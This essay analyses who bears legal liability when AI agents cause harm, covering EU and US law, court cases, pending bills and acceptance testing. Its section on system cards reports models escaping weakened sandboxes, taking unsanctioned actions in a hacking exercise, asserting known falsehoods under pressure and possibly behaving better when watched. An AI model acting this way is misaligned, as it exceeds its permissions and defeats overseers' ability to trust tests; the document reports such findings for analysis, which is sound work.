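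A deploying organization will most often be liable as a negligent user. Herbosch gives the example of a doctor who relies on an AI tool while fully aware of its error rate. He would hold users more accountable the better they can understand the risk. That standard would count against the agency for dropping its caseworker's sign-off, but perhaps not for failing to foresee the effect of a model update.

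A public agency may have sovereign immunity, a government's protection from suits it hasn't consented to. The US government has consented to many negligence claims but not to those that challenge its discretionary choices. Where immunity applies, the supplier may be the only party left to sue.

### The European Union's new Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a product liability law from 1985. It covers products that enter the market after December 8, 2026, and makes their manufacturers liable for defects even if they were not at fault.

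The European Union's new law, the *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), treats software as a product. According to the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that open the directive, this includes software that customers reach through the cloud, and a provider of an AI system is a manufacturer. A company that develops a product for its own use is also a manufacturer, so an agency that builds its own agent can be one. Free and open-source software is exempt if its author supplies it outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

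The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive uses a single test, whether the product provides the safety that the public is entitled to expect, instead of the three American categories. Unlike most product liability law, its recitals specifically address unexpected behavior. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop such behavior remains liable for the harm it causes. The manufacturer also cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect in the manual.

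**Control after the sale.** Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that the defect probably arose after they sold the product. Hilbert identified this gap. Under the Directive, the defense fails if the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, including an update or the lack of a necessary safety update. A manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates, and it also controls updates that it authorizes others to supply. If the failure in the benefits case had injured somebody, the integrator could not have defended itself by showing that its product worked before it accepted the developer's update. The developer would have been liable as the maker of a defective component unless it proved that the integrator's design caused the defect, presumably by pointing to the missing line of instructions.

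Anyone who makes a **substantial modification** to a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then sells it or puts it into service, becomes its manufacturer. Product safety rules may define which changes are substantial. Where they set no threshold, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also increases the danger. The party that made the change can avoid liability by proving that the defect lay in a part the change did not affect. The modified product also counts as new from the date of the change, even if the change came from an update or an AI system's continuous learning. An agent sold in 2025 could therefore come under the new rules if an update in 2027 substantially modifies it.

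Disputes over retraining will probably be about whether the developer consented to it. A developer that sells a retraining service arguably authorizes what its customers do with it, and so keeps control of the result. A developer that only publishes its weights has a better argument that it did not consent.

**Evidence.** Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes the product defective if the defendant doesn't comply, or if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. Under the recitals, a missing log counts as such a breach where the law requires logging. In technically complex cases, a claimant who faces excessive difficulty proving a defect or its causal role need only show that it is likely. Under the recitals, the claimant doesn't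 have to explain how an AI system works. Defendants may rebut all of these presumptions.

A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that the most advanced knowledge available while it controlled the product would not have revealed the defect. This defense may matter more for AI than for any other product, because developers cannot predict everything a model will do. But many tendencies show up in the right test, and a developer that never ran that test will struggle to prove that the test would have found nothing. The rule thus gives developers some reason to investigate, but it doesn't fully address Ramakrishnan's worry about companies that avoid creating evidence, because a court cannot order a company to disclose a report that nobody wrote.

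If an integrator and a developer are both liable, their liability is joint and several, and national law governs reimbursement between them. Contracts cannot reduce what the victim receives, and they can reduce reimbursement only when a small software company has the integrator agree not to seek repayment from it.

Carelessness by a third party doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability. If a patient is injured because a diagnostic system was defective and a hospital ignored its alerts, the manufacturer owes the patient full compensation. Whether the manufacturer can recover part of that from the hospital depends on national law and the contract between them. In the worked example, putting the whole loss on the developer led it to test but left the customer with no reason to monitor. The Directive creates the same risk wherever national law and contracts don't pass some of the cost back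 to the deploying organization.

Member states have until December 9, 2026, to write the Directive into national law, and many are late. The law firm Reed Smith counted three that had finished by July: Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia. Twelve more had draft legislation, including Germany, whose parliament held a first reading on March 4, according to A&O Shearman's *Germany*. The other twelve were further behind. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) lists differences between the drafts, including on undiscoverable defects and the scope of disclosure, although the Directive aims at uniform rules. The delay matters to victims because a directive alone does not create duties between private parties. In a state without a new law, judges will have to interpret the old law in line with the Directive as far as the old law's wording allows.

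### Whose losses fall outside

The European Union's Directive would do little for the people in the benefits case. They lost money they should have received, and the Directive compensates only for death, personal injury, damaged property, and destroyed or corrupted data. Pure economic loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not trigger liability. The claimants could appeal against the agency's decisions or sue under national negligence law. A claimant whose health collapsed after the payments stopped would have suffered a personal injury, but would still have to link it to the defect.

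The agency itself has no claim under the Directive, which covers only harm to natural persons. They cannot recover for property they use exclusively for work, or for data they use even partly for work.

American law reaches a similar result through the economic-loss rule, which bars many claims in tort (the law of civil wrongs outside contract) when the only harm is financial. In the leading case, *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), companies that had chartered four supertankers sued the maker of the turbines, which had malfunctioned and damaged only themselves. The Supreme Court held that a manufacturer in a commercial relationship has no tort duty to prevent a product from damaging itself, reasoning that a commercial buyer can insure against such losses and bargain for a warranty. The case arose under maritime law, but most states have a comparable rule. Exceptions include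 fraud and damage to other property. If an AI agent wipes a customer's database, it is unclear whether the property exception applies, because courts disagree about whether data is property.

So if the agency has to pay staff overtime to reopen 1,200 files, it will recover that money only if its contract says so. The Supreme Court's reasoning suits a shipping company that negotiates over turbines better than a small agency that accepted a supplier's standard terms and could not see how the supplier had tested the product.

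### How courts have divided the blame

The clearest division of responsibility so far comes from *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about a car crash. In 2019, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, while the driver was reaching for a dropped phone. It hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides and badly injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. The judge dismissed a manufacturing-defect claim before trial but sent the design and warning claims to the jury. In August 2025, jurors found the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. They set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. In February 2026, the judge refused to overturn the verdict.

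Florida makes each party pay only its own percentage. With joint and several liability, the victims could have collected the full $129 million from Tesla, and under the EU Directive the driver's carelessness would not have reduced what Tesla owed them. Jurors assign percentages after judging how each side behaved, so Tesla's 33% was not a fixed share like the one that failed in the worked example. A company that expects this has some reason to improve its design even if its customers are careless, though it cannot easily predict its percentage.

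Other laws can make a supplier liable when product liability does not, as the discrimination case *Mobley v. Workday* shows. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software. All of them rejected him, one at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Workday argued that federal employment law covers employers and not their software suppliers. In July 2024, a federal judge in California held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent because they had allegedly delegated rejecting candidates to it. In May 2025, she let the age-discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates, and the employers remain liable for their own hiring. If this theory survives, a supplier will share its customers'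 legal duties whenever its product takes over one of their decisions.

In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for false statements in the AI summaries that appear above its search results. As Schneier reports, Google argued that users can check the answers and generally know not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected both arguments and treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business activities. Because Google built and runs the system, the court did not have to divide responsibility between companies. But the ruling limits how much responsibility a company can pass to users with a disclaimer. Schneier describes what will follow if the ruling holds, so it is too early to treat it as settled law.

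Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes two other groups of lawsuits. About a dozen are against OpenAI, a developer, over deaths and mental distress. In several others, patients are suing health insurers, which are deploying organizations, for allegedly using AI to deny care their doctors had recommended. These patients have a contract with the insurers.

### When the customer is a government

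A supplier to the US government may have a defense that other suppliers lack. It comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter crashed into the water during a training exercise and its co-pilot drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch should have opened inward, but the government's contract called for a hatch that opened outward. The Supreme Court held that state tort law gives way in such a case on three conditions:

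- the United States approved reasonably precise specifications;
- the equipment conformed to them;
- the supplier warned the United States about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The idea is that a suit over a government decision should not proceed merely because the victim has named the contractor as defendant.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) limits the defense. In 2016, an Afghan man working under Fluor, a military contractor, set off a suicide bomb at Bagram Airfield. The bomb killed five people and severely injured Winston Hencely, a soldier who had tried to question him. The Army had approved the man's employment, but it found that Fluor had failed to supervise him as its contract required. Lower courts dismissed Hencely's suit because it arose from combat operations. On April 22, 2026, the Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. The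 defense protects a contractor only when the government directed the conduct at issue, and the government had neither ordered nor authorized Fluor's lapses. The case went back to the appeals court, so no court has yet held Fluor liable.

The dissenting justices argued that state courts should not second-guess security on a base in a war zone. Congress could adopt their position by statute. The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes this option and several narrower ones in its summary of the decision.

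In *Hencely*, the U.S. Supreme Court repeats two examples from *Boyle* that are useful for AI, though no part of the opinion is about software. The first is a stock model, meaning an item the supplier sells to everyone, for which the defense generally fails. The second is an air conditioner for which the government specifies the cooling capacity but not the construction. Its maker can satisfy both the contract and a state-law duty to include a safety feature, so there is no conflict and no defense. In most AI purchases, the agency similarly states a task and perhaps an accuracy rate, and the supplier provides a commercial model whose behavior nobody wrote down in detail.

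The government contractor defense depends on the government having approved reasonably precise specifications. That is more plausible for choices people can read, such as permissions, system instructions and the level of human review, than for a trained model's weights. An agency could freeze a version, test it and approve that exact file, which is in one sense the most precise specification possible. But officials cannot tell from billions of numbers how the model will treat a blurred photograph, and approving a feature ought to mean having considered it. If a federal agency instead ordered an agent that closes claims without human sign-off, after the supplier had warned of the danger, a suit over the missing sign-off would challenge the agency's own decision.

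Anomalies also make the defense harder to establish. If the behavior departs from the specification, the supplier fails *Boyle*'s second condition, that the product conform to it. If the specification was silent, the supplier is in the position of the air-conditioner maker. The defense might become available once the government knows about the anomaly. In *Lewis v. Babcock Industries* (1993), a federal appeals court accepted that the government can approve a design by reordering it with knowledge of the alleged defect. An agency that learns of a model's tendency and renews the contract without changes might protect its supplier in the same way.

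The duty to warn gives suppliers a reason to disclose the dangers they know about, but no incentive to look for others. Because the defense protects federal decisions, it would not ordinarily help a company that sells to a state benefits agency.

### Three bills and the case for leaving the law alone

Three proposals in Congress would hold different parties liable. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, mainly targets developers. It would classify AI systems as products and let victims sue in federal court over defective design, inadequate warnings or broken express warranties. A deploying organization would take on a developer's liability if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. This rule resembles the EU's approach, though an agency that was only careless in supervising an AI agent would seem to fall outside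 it.

The AI Agent Accountability Act, by Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, covers a narrower kind of harm. It would make both developers and operators of agents liable, in civil and criminal law, for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley planned to hold companies liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence, so a developer that skipped a worthwhile test through ordinary carelessness would not be reckless. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) instead describes developers' duty as placing reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities, which sounds closer to negligence. On either reading, the bill would not help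 the benefits claimants, because the agent had permission to close their files.

Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act goes furthest in holding developers liable. It would make them responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would also make suits by third parties easier. The draft's effect on deploying organizations would depend on whether developers could recover part of the cost from careless customers.

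The Trump administration sees no need for new rules. Stanciuc reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, argue that existing liability law works better. Their argument has some merit. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told senators that the common law has long adapted old principles to new situations, and Herbosch thinks targeted adjustments would be enough for today's agents. Courts can also draw inferences without understanding how a model works internally. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from the event itself.

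Critics answer that some harms leave victims with no one to sue. The main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to show when an AI agent breaks into a system without being told to. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, with nobody liable. Under negligence law, victims can recover only if they prove that a person was careless. Despite his confidence in the common law, Ohm told the same hearing that Congress should adopt strict liability for AI developers.

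Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed when creators are "liable for what they build and generate". Taken literally, that principle is closer to Trahan's draft than to the law he was defending. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. Without strict liability, plaintiffs would have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, and there is little agreement on what reasonable care requires.

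## When warning the buyer is enough: the learned-intermediary rule

Courts have worked out in some detail whom a supplier has to warn, which is one part of reasonable care. A manufacturer must normally warn the people who use its product, but under the learned-intermediary rule, a drug company that has adequately warned the prescribing doctor does not have to warn the patient. If the same rule covered AI, a developer that told a hospital about a model's weaknesses would not have to warn the patients itself.

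### The drug rule and its limits

The rule's premises are that the doctor has the training to understand a technical warning, knows the patient's condition and other medicines, and decides independently whether to prescribe. *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) explains that the doctor then has a duty to tell the patient about the risks. A patient who never hears about them can sue the doctor for malpractice or for failing to obtain informed consent.

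The learned-intermediary rule may not protect a manufacturer when one of the rule's premises fails. In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), a baby developed polio after a nurse at a Texas public clinic gave her an oral vaccine. The manufacturer had put a warning in the package, but no doctor had considered whether this child should have the vaccine. A federal appeals court held that the manufacturer should have made sure the warning reached her parents, because it had reason to know that clinics were giving the vaccine without an individual medical decision.

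The rule does not protect a maker whose warning to the doctor was inadequate. In 1999, New Jersey's highest court also refused to shield drug makers that advertise directly to patients, though few other states have followed it. The rule covers only claims about warnings. Medical Economics (2025) describes lawsuits against Philips over medical devices. Physicians had recommended the devices and managed their use, but Philips still ended up liable because the devices were defective.

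### Rules for industrial buyers

Two related rules fit companies and armed forces more closely. Under the sophisticated-user rule, a manufacturer need not warn people who know of a danger or should know of it from their trade. In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), a trained air-conditioning technician sued over toxic gas that forms when refrigerant gets hot. The California Supreme Court ruled against him because technicians with his training could be expected to know about the gas, whether or not he did.

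Under the bulk-supplier rule, a supplier may rely on a knowledgeable buyer to warn the workers who will handle a material. The rule covers materials that arrive by the truckload, with no package to label and no contact between the supplier and those workers. A developer that sells model access to an integrator is in a similar position because it seldom knows who will use the finished product.

However, courts limit what a supplier can assume about its buyer. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), the defendant had supplied crocidolite, an especially dangerous type of asbestos, to the pipe maker Johns-Manville. Johns-Manville knew a great deal about asbestos, but there was no evidence that it knew of crocidolite's particular danger or that the supplier had actually relied on it to warn anyone. The California Supreme Court let a verdict against the supplier stand. Similarly, a bank might know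 that language models invent facts but not know what last month's update changed.

### Whether the buyer can judge a model

A hospital can often judge a single output. Etkin and Joralemon cite a test in which ChatGPT found no interaction between Paxlovid, a Covid drug, and the blood-pressure drug verapamil. The combination can cause dangerously low blood pressure, and they write that any prescriber would recognize the danger. Predicting which answers the system will get wrong next is much harder for the hospital. Some outputs can't be checked this way at all, such as a risk score that combines hundreds of measurements. Etkin and Joralemon note that scholars have questioned whether a doctor can be a meaningful intermediary for a system whose reasoning is opaque.

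Large banks come closer to being sophisticated users. They employ people to validate the statistical models they use for lending, and those people can test a new system on past loan applications whose outcomes they know. But their results apply only to the version they tested.

Ministries vary more. A defense ministry may have its own evaluators, while a benefits agency may have nobody who could interpret a developer's test results. The benefits agency does know its rules and its claimants, so the premise about knowing the case fits it better than the premise about expertise. But it loses even that advantage if the AI agent handles claims that no caseworker opens.

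### System cards as warnings

Developers give their fullest warnings in system cards, the documents published with a new model describing its tests, abilities and known faults. Some entries would make good warnings by the standards of drug law. In the card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that the model was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models and more often followed system instructions to assert claims it knew to be false. An integrator that reads this can check its own instructions for anything that pushes the model toward false statements.

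Other entries are harder to find or to use. The card for Mythos 5 ran to 319 pages, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. American drug labels follow a fixed order and put the gravest dangers in a box at the top, but system cards have no such standard. Much of their content also concerns dangers to society at large. The card for Mythos 5.2 includes a summary by METR (2026), an outside evaluator, of how far the model could automate AI research. METR drafted the text, and Anthropic could edit it before METR signed off. The summary wouldn't help a benefits agency predict how the model would handle a blurred photograph.

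A card can also state a conclusion without giving readers the means to assess it. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the next threshold for biological danger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but complained that it was unclear what result would have crossed the threshold.

Short summaries can also give buyers too little warning. At launch, Anthropic described Mythos 5's level of misaligned behavior as low, based on an automated assessment. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported on a hacking exercise in which it had given the model internet access and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) recounts that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. Both findings can be accurate, because the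 exercise was an unusual setting, but a buyer who had read only the word "low" would not have expected those actions.

The warning also has to reach the people who set permissions. System cards are public, but an agency that buys a finished product would need to know which model and version it runs on. Busy professionals may not read the warning. In *Clinical AI liability lands on you, not the vendor* (2026), Silvertooth, a psychiatrist, describes routinely clicking "I agree" without reading the terms, including for an update to a clinical tool. Silvertooth now reads such terms and considers them the most honest risk disclosures in digital health, because lawyers write them to settle who is liable. But terms can be honest about liability without explaining how the tool fails.

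### What a buyer can do with 3.1%

The figures on sandbox escapes are among the most specific warnings available. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that, in deliberately weakened sandboxes, Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. The result also matters to ordinary buyers because the widely available Fable is, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the same underlying model with stronger safeguards in cybersecurity and biology.

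*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how Anthropic now tests for this behavior. The agent gets a routine task, a flawed sandbox, and something outside the sandbox that would help it finish. A Chinese news report, 杨's *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (2026), reports 26 kinds of flawed sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios, all run without the safeguards Anthropic's products normally have.

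The rate depends heavily on what one counts. Recent models, including Mythos 5.2, reached outside the sandbox or tried to in 21% to 32% of Siren scenarios, but they used something outside it without reasonable grounds to think they were allowed to in only 0.6% to 1.6%. A hospital worried about misuse of patient records might care most about the lower range. On a military network, the attempt itself may be a security incident, so the higher range matters.

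None of these percentages predicts how often a buyer will have trouble. Suppose an agency's agent carries out 10,000 tasks a month. Applying the 3.1% directly would give 310 breaches a month, but Anthropic designed the scenarios to be tempting, and most office work isn't. If one task in a thousand offers both a gap in the sandbox and something useful beyond it, the agency should expect about four breaches a year, or about 47 with Mythos 5. The one in a thousand is a guess, and only the agency or its integrator could replace it with a real count. Even then, the estimate could be too low, because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it does at work. Side-effect rates on drug labels are easier to apply because they come from trials on patients with the condition the drug treats, whereas the Siren scenarios weren't sampled from customers' tasks.

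The comparison between models is more useful, because a buyer still running Mythos 5 can see that the newer version did this about a twelfth as often in tests. Even more usefully, O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that simple precautions cut how often models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%. One is to describe the sandbox and its limits in the system instructions, and to tell the model to stop and report when it lacks permission. An integrator could probably do this in an afternoon, and one that had read the advice and ignored it would have a poor excuse. Anthropic adds that these measures do not replace repairing the sandbox.

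### Whether a person decides

Etkin and Joralemon distinguish AI that works behind a clinician from AI that advises patients directly. When software in the health record flags a drug interaction or suggests a dose, a doctor decides what to do, and the learned-intermediary rule may protect the developer from failure-to-warn claims. When a patient asks a chatbot and acts on the answer, there is no intermediary, so a maker's duty to warn runs directly to the patient, although it is unsettled which kind of liability would apply to an AI developer. In a 2024 survey of 2,406 American adults that Etkin and Joralemon cite, 21.5% had used ChatGPT for health information, and nearly a third of those had changed their medication because of it. The German ruling against Google suggests that a general reminder that AI makes mistakes may not be an adequate warning.

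In the benefits case, the integrator could argue that warning the agency was enough while a caseworker signed off on every closure. Once the agency dropped the sign-off, the claimants were much like the child in the Texas clinic, because nobody made an individual decision about them. The integrator hadn't made that change, but the maker's duty in *Reyes* depended on what it had reason to know, and the integrator's own logs might have shown closures without approval.

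If the reminders had included a direct warning that the system sometimes fails to read photographs, many of these claimants would probably have sent the document again.

### The RISE Act

A bill in Congress would give developers much broader protection in return for disclosure. U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, would make a developer immune from civil liability for errors its product makes while a learned professional is using it to serve a client. The developer would have to publish two documents before release and keep them current:

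- a model card, covering training data, evaluation methods, performance, intended uses and limitations;
- the model specification, including system instructions that users can't see and the guidance given to people who rate the model's outputs during training.

The developer could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. It would also have to give professionals clear documentation of known limitations, failure modes and suitable uses. The immunity would not cover recklessness or willful misconduct, and victims could still sue for fraud.

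Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the bill in June 2025. In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, her office argues that current law exposes developers to lawsuits even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly, and that differing state rules discourage investment. VentureBeat emphasizes that developers who want immunity would have to let professionals see inside their products. Economic theory gives this requirement some support, since Hay and Spier's case for making users liable depends on users seeing what the maker has invested in safety. The bill also counts companies that sell a product under their own brand as developers, so an integrator that wanted immunity would have to publish the instructions it had written.

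The bargain depends on whether the documents let a professional judge the product's quality, and the system cards give reasons to doubt that they do. The RISE Act's immunity also goes far beyond the drug rule. A drug company that has properly warned doctors can still face a claim that the drug itself is defective, whereas the Act would block design claims and ordinary negligence claims as well. A developer with this immunity would have reason to test only if customers paid more for a tested product.

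The deadlines are also loose. A developer would have 30 days to update its documents after releasing a new version or discovering a material failure mode, which is longer than the whole episode in the benefits case lasted. The deadline for failure modes starts only when the developer discovers one, so a developer that doesn't investigate can put it off indefinitely.

The RISE Act would not have covered the benefits case anyway. It defines a learned professional as a licensed individual with a duty of care to clients, such as a doctor or lawyer. An agency is not an individual, and its caseworkers usually have no license. Most purchases by governments and industrial firms would stay under existing law.

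The RISE Act has not advanced beyond the Senate Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview*. It was supposed to take effect on December 1, 2025. In August 2026, the law firm Steptoe's tracker of federal AI bills (2026) listed only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The RISE Act will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027.

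### The moral crumple zone

Rules that rely on a professional can leave that person with blame for things they could not control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human in an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the reactor core, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Believing there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had ignored problems with clogged filters and the plant's design had misled the operators.

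Some doctors already expect similar treatment. *A Pilot Study of Junior Medical Officers in Sydney, Australia* asked who would be responsible if a patient was harmed in a case where AI had been used. Of those who answered, 38% named the clinician alone, and nobody named the developer alone. A psychiatrist interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* expected to be liable as the clinician of record, even if the software's recommendation was wrong.

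An article on AIhub adds that people in this position take on the work of correcting the AI, while the AI gets credit for the resulting reliability. This could explain why an agency drops a sign-off. Caseworkers catch the mistakes, few complaints arrive, and managers conclude that the checking is unnecessary.

The law can also discourage the independent judgment on which the rule depends. One speaker at a National Academies workshop called it "a huge risk to override a machine and then be wrong." In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, an experiment with 2,000 American adults, participants judged doctors less liable when they had accepted an AI tool's advice, even if the advice departed from standard care. This is partly reassuring, since it suggests that juries won't always blame the doctor, but it also gives doctors who want to avoid lawsuits a reason to agree with the software.

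The reply to Elish is that organizations can make professional judgment real if they give reviewers enough time, training and authority. Time matters most. The 1,200 wrongful closures came to 80 per working day, and at five minutes each they would have taken a caseworker more than six and a half hours a day, before any of the justified closures. If an agency gives one person an hour for all of them, that person can do little more than sign. Reviewers also need training on how this particular system fails, with examples, and they need to be able to refuse a recommendation without defending every refusal to a manager who is counting closed files. Etkin and Joralemon advise doctors to record their reasons whether they accept or reject a tool's suggestion, which makes it a little harder to agree by reflex.

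Professionals may still acquire duties concerning AI they didn't choose. Etkin and Joralemon argue that malpractice law may come to require doctors to ask patients whether a chatbot has advised them about their medicines. Failing to ask would be a new kind of fault, but asking takes a few seconds and is entirely within the doctor's control, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island had no comparable way to learn the water level.

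### When a warning should shift responsibility

A warning should shift responsibility only for the behavior it describes, and only once the buyer has had a chance to act on it. A notice that AI can make mistakes fails the first condition. To warn adequately in the benefits case, the developer would have had to tell the integrator, before the update, that the new version interrupted tasks less often and might treat unreadable input as missing. The integrator would then have had to explain to the agency what this meant for photographed documents. After that, it would be fair to hold the integrator responsible for skipping its tests and the agency for dropping its sign-off.

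The buyer must also be able to use the warning. A defense ministry with its own evaluators can reasonably take on more responsibility than a small agency that has none, and a supplier that knows it is selling to the small agency shouldn't rely on expertise the agency lacks. The supplier could provide test cases the agency can run, or keep the old version available until the agency is ready.

If the supplier relies on a human reviewer, the reviewer needs the time, training and authority to disagree. If the supplier's logs show that someone approves every closure within four seconds, the supplier has reason to know that nobody is exercising judgment. It should then raise the matter with the agency and stop treating the reviewer as a safeguard.

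A warning is a poor substitute for an easy fix. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, generally favors a reasonable safer design over a warning about a dangerous one. An integrator that could add one line sending illegible documents to a caseworker should add it, even if it has clearly warned the agency that the line is missing.

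## Testing before acceptance

A warning covers only the faults a supplier already knows about and chooses to disclose. Testing lets the buyer look for others. US government agencies have a strong reason to test what they buy before formally accepting it, because afterwards they can rarely object to a fault that a reasonable inspection would have shown.

### Inspection and acceptance in US government buying

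Federal inspection clauses let an agency test what it is buying, more than once if the tests are reasonable. If the contract doesn't name a test, the agency can choose the method, provided it is accurate and reasonably designed to check compliance with the contract. The agency cannot use that choice to demand better performance than the contract requires. If the contract requires only "accurate document handling", the agency can therefore test the system on blurred photographs, but it will struggle to show that a failure breaches the contract.

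If a delivery does not conform to the contract, the agency can reject it or order the supplier to correct it. If the supplier fails to do so, the agency can pay someone else to correct it and charge the supplier, keep the product at a lower price, or terminate the contract for default. Under some clauses, the supplier also pays for retesting.

The standard clause for fixed-price supplies makes acceptance conclusive except for latent defects, fraud, gross mistakes amounting to fraud, and anything else the contract provides for, such as a warranty. The agency must prove that an exception applies. For a latent defect, it must show that the defect existed at acceptance, that it did not know of the defect, and that a reasonable inspection would not have revealed it. A defect that an ordinary test would have revealed is not latent, even if the agency skipped the test.

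To prove fraud, the agency must show that the supplier misrepresented or concealed an important fact, knowingly or recklessly and with intent to mislead, and that the agency relied on this and suffered a loss. A gross mistake amounting to fraud has the same elements except intent to mislead. An integrator that reported 400 clean test runs and left out 30 failures would be at risk under both exceptions.

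Although only an authorized official can accept a delivery, an agency can also accept by implication if it waits so long to reject the product that the delay harms the supplier, or if it uses the product as its own. A benefits agency that uses an AI agent on live claims while its evaluators are still testing it may already have accepted it. A written trial period would avoid this problem.

The government has been rewriting the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which contains these clauses. An April 2025 executive order called for keeping only provisions that are required by statute or necessary for sound purchasing, and agencies began adopting shorter text before the formal rulemaking. A dispute over acceptance depends mainly on the clause in the signed contract, so agencies that bought the same product a year apart may have different wording in their contracts.

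Government agencies traditionally do less testing of commercial purchases, which probably include most AI products. The agency generally relies on the supplier's own quality assurance, and the supplier promises to deliver only items that meet the contract's requirements. The standard commercial terms still let the agency inspect, and they do not describe acceptance as conclusive. But the agency must use its rights within a reasonable time after it discovered the defect or should have, and before the item's condition changes substantially, unless the defect caused the change.

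### Building the test

The requirement "The agent handles documents accurately" is too vague to test. A testable version would require the agent to send the claim to a caseworker and leave it open when it cannot read a document. The contract should also classify partial failures, such as when the agent sends an unnecessary reminder but correctly leaves the claim open.

The best scenarios come from the agency's own files, because the agency knows how last year's claims should have been decided. Testing the agent on a random sample of those claims gives an estimate of how often it will fail at ordinary work. A separate, hand-picked set can cover situations caseworkers find difficult, such as blurred photographs, a letter in the wrong claimant's file, or a database that stops responding halfway through. A combined failure rate would not describe the agent's performance on either set.

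In the benefits case, the hand-picked set would have mattered more. If the updated model mishandled 60% of the documents it could not read, a test on four blurred photographs would have had a 97% chance of exposing the fault. A test on thirty thousand clean scans would have missed it, because the model could read them.

The results apply only to the configuration tested, so the contract should record the model version, the system instructions, the connected tools and permissions, and settings such as how long the model may reason. If the product automatically calls the newest version of a model, the results may be out of date within weeks.

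It makes sense for the integrator to provide the test environment, since it knows how to run the product, and for the agency to write the scenarios and keep some of them private. If the integrator wrote them, it would know exactly what to tune the product for. The agency also cannot assume that specialists have already found every problem. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some outside testers get far less time with models before release than they used to. Both the integrator and the agency should see the failed runs, and so should the developer if the fault lies in the model. Once a supplier has seen a scenario, the agency needs a new one for the next round.

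The acceptance rules can discourage thorough testing. If an agency tests more than a reasonable buyer would, finds a rare fault and accepts the system anyway, it loses the latent-defect exception for that fault, which it would have kept if it had never looked. The agency can protect itself by withholding acceptance or getting a written promise of correction, but an official under pressure to launch still has some reason not to order the extra tests.

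### How many runs a buyer needs

If a system fails with probability p on each run, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)^n. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the buyer must get that figure down to 5%, which takes ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) runs, rounded up.

| True failure rate | Runs needed | Time to review them at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1% | 72 | 6 hours |
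| 0.8% | 373 | 31 hours |
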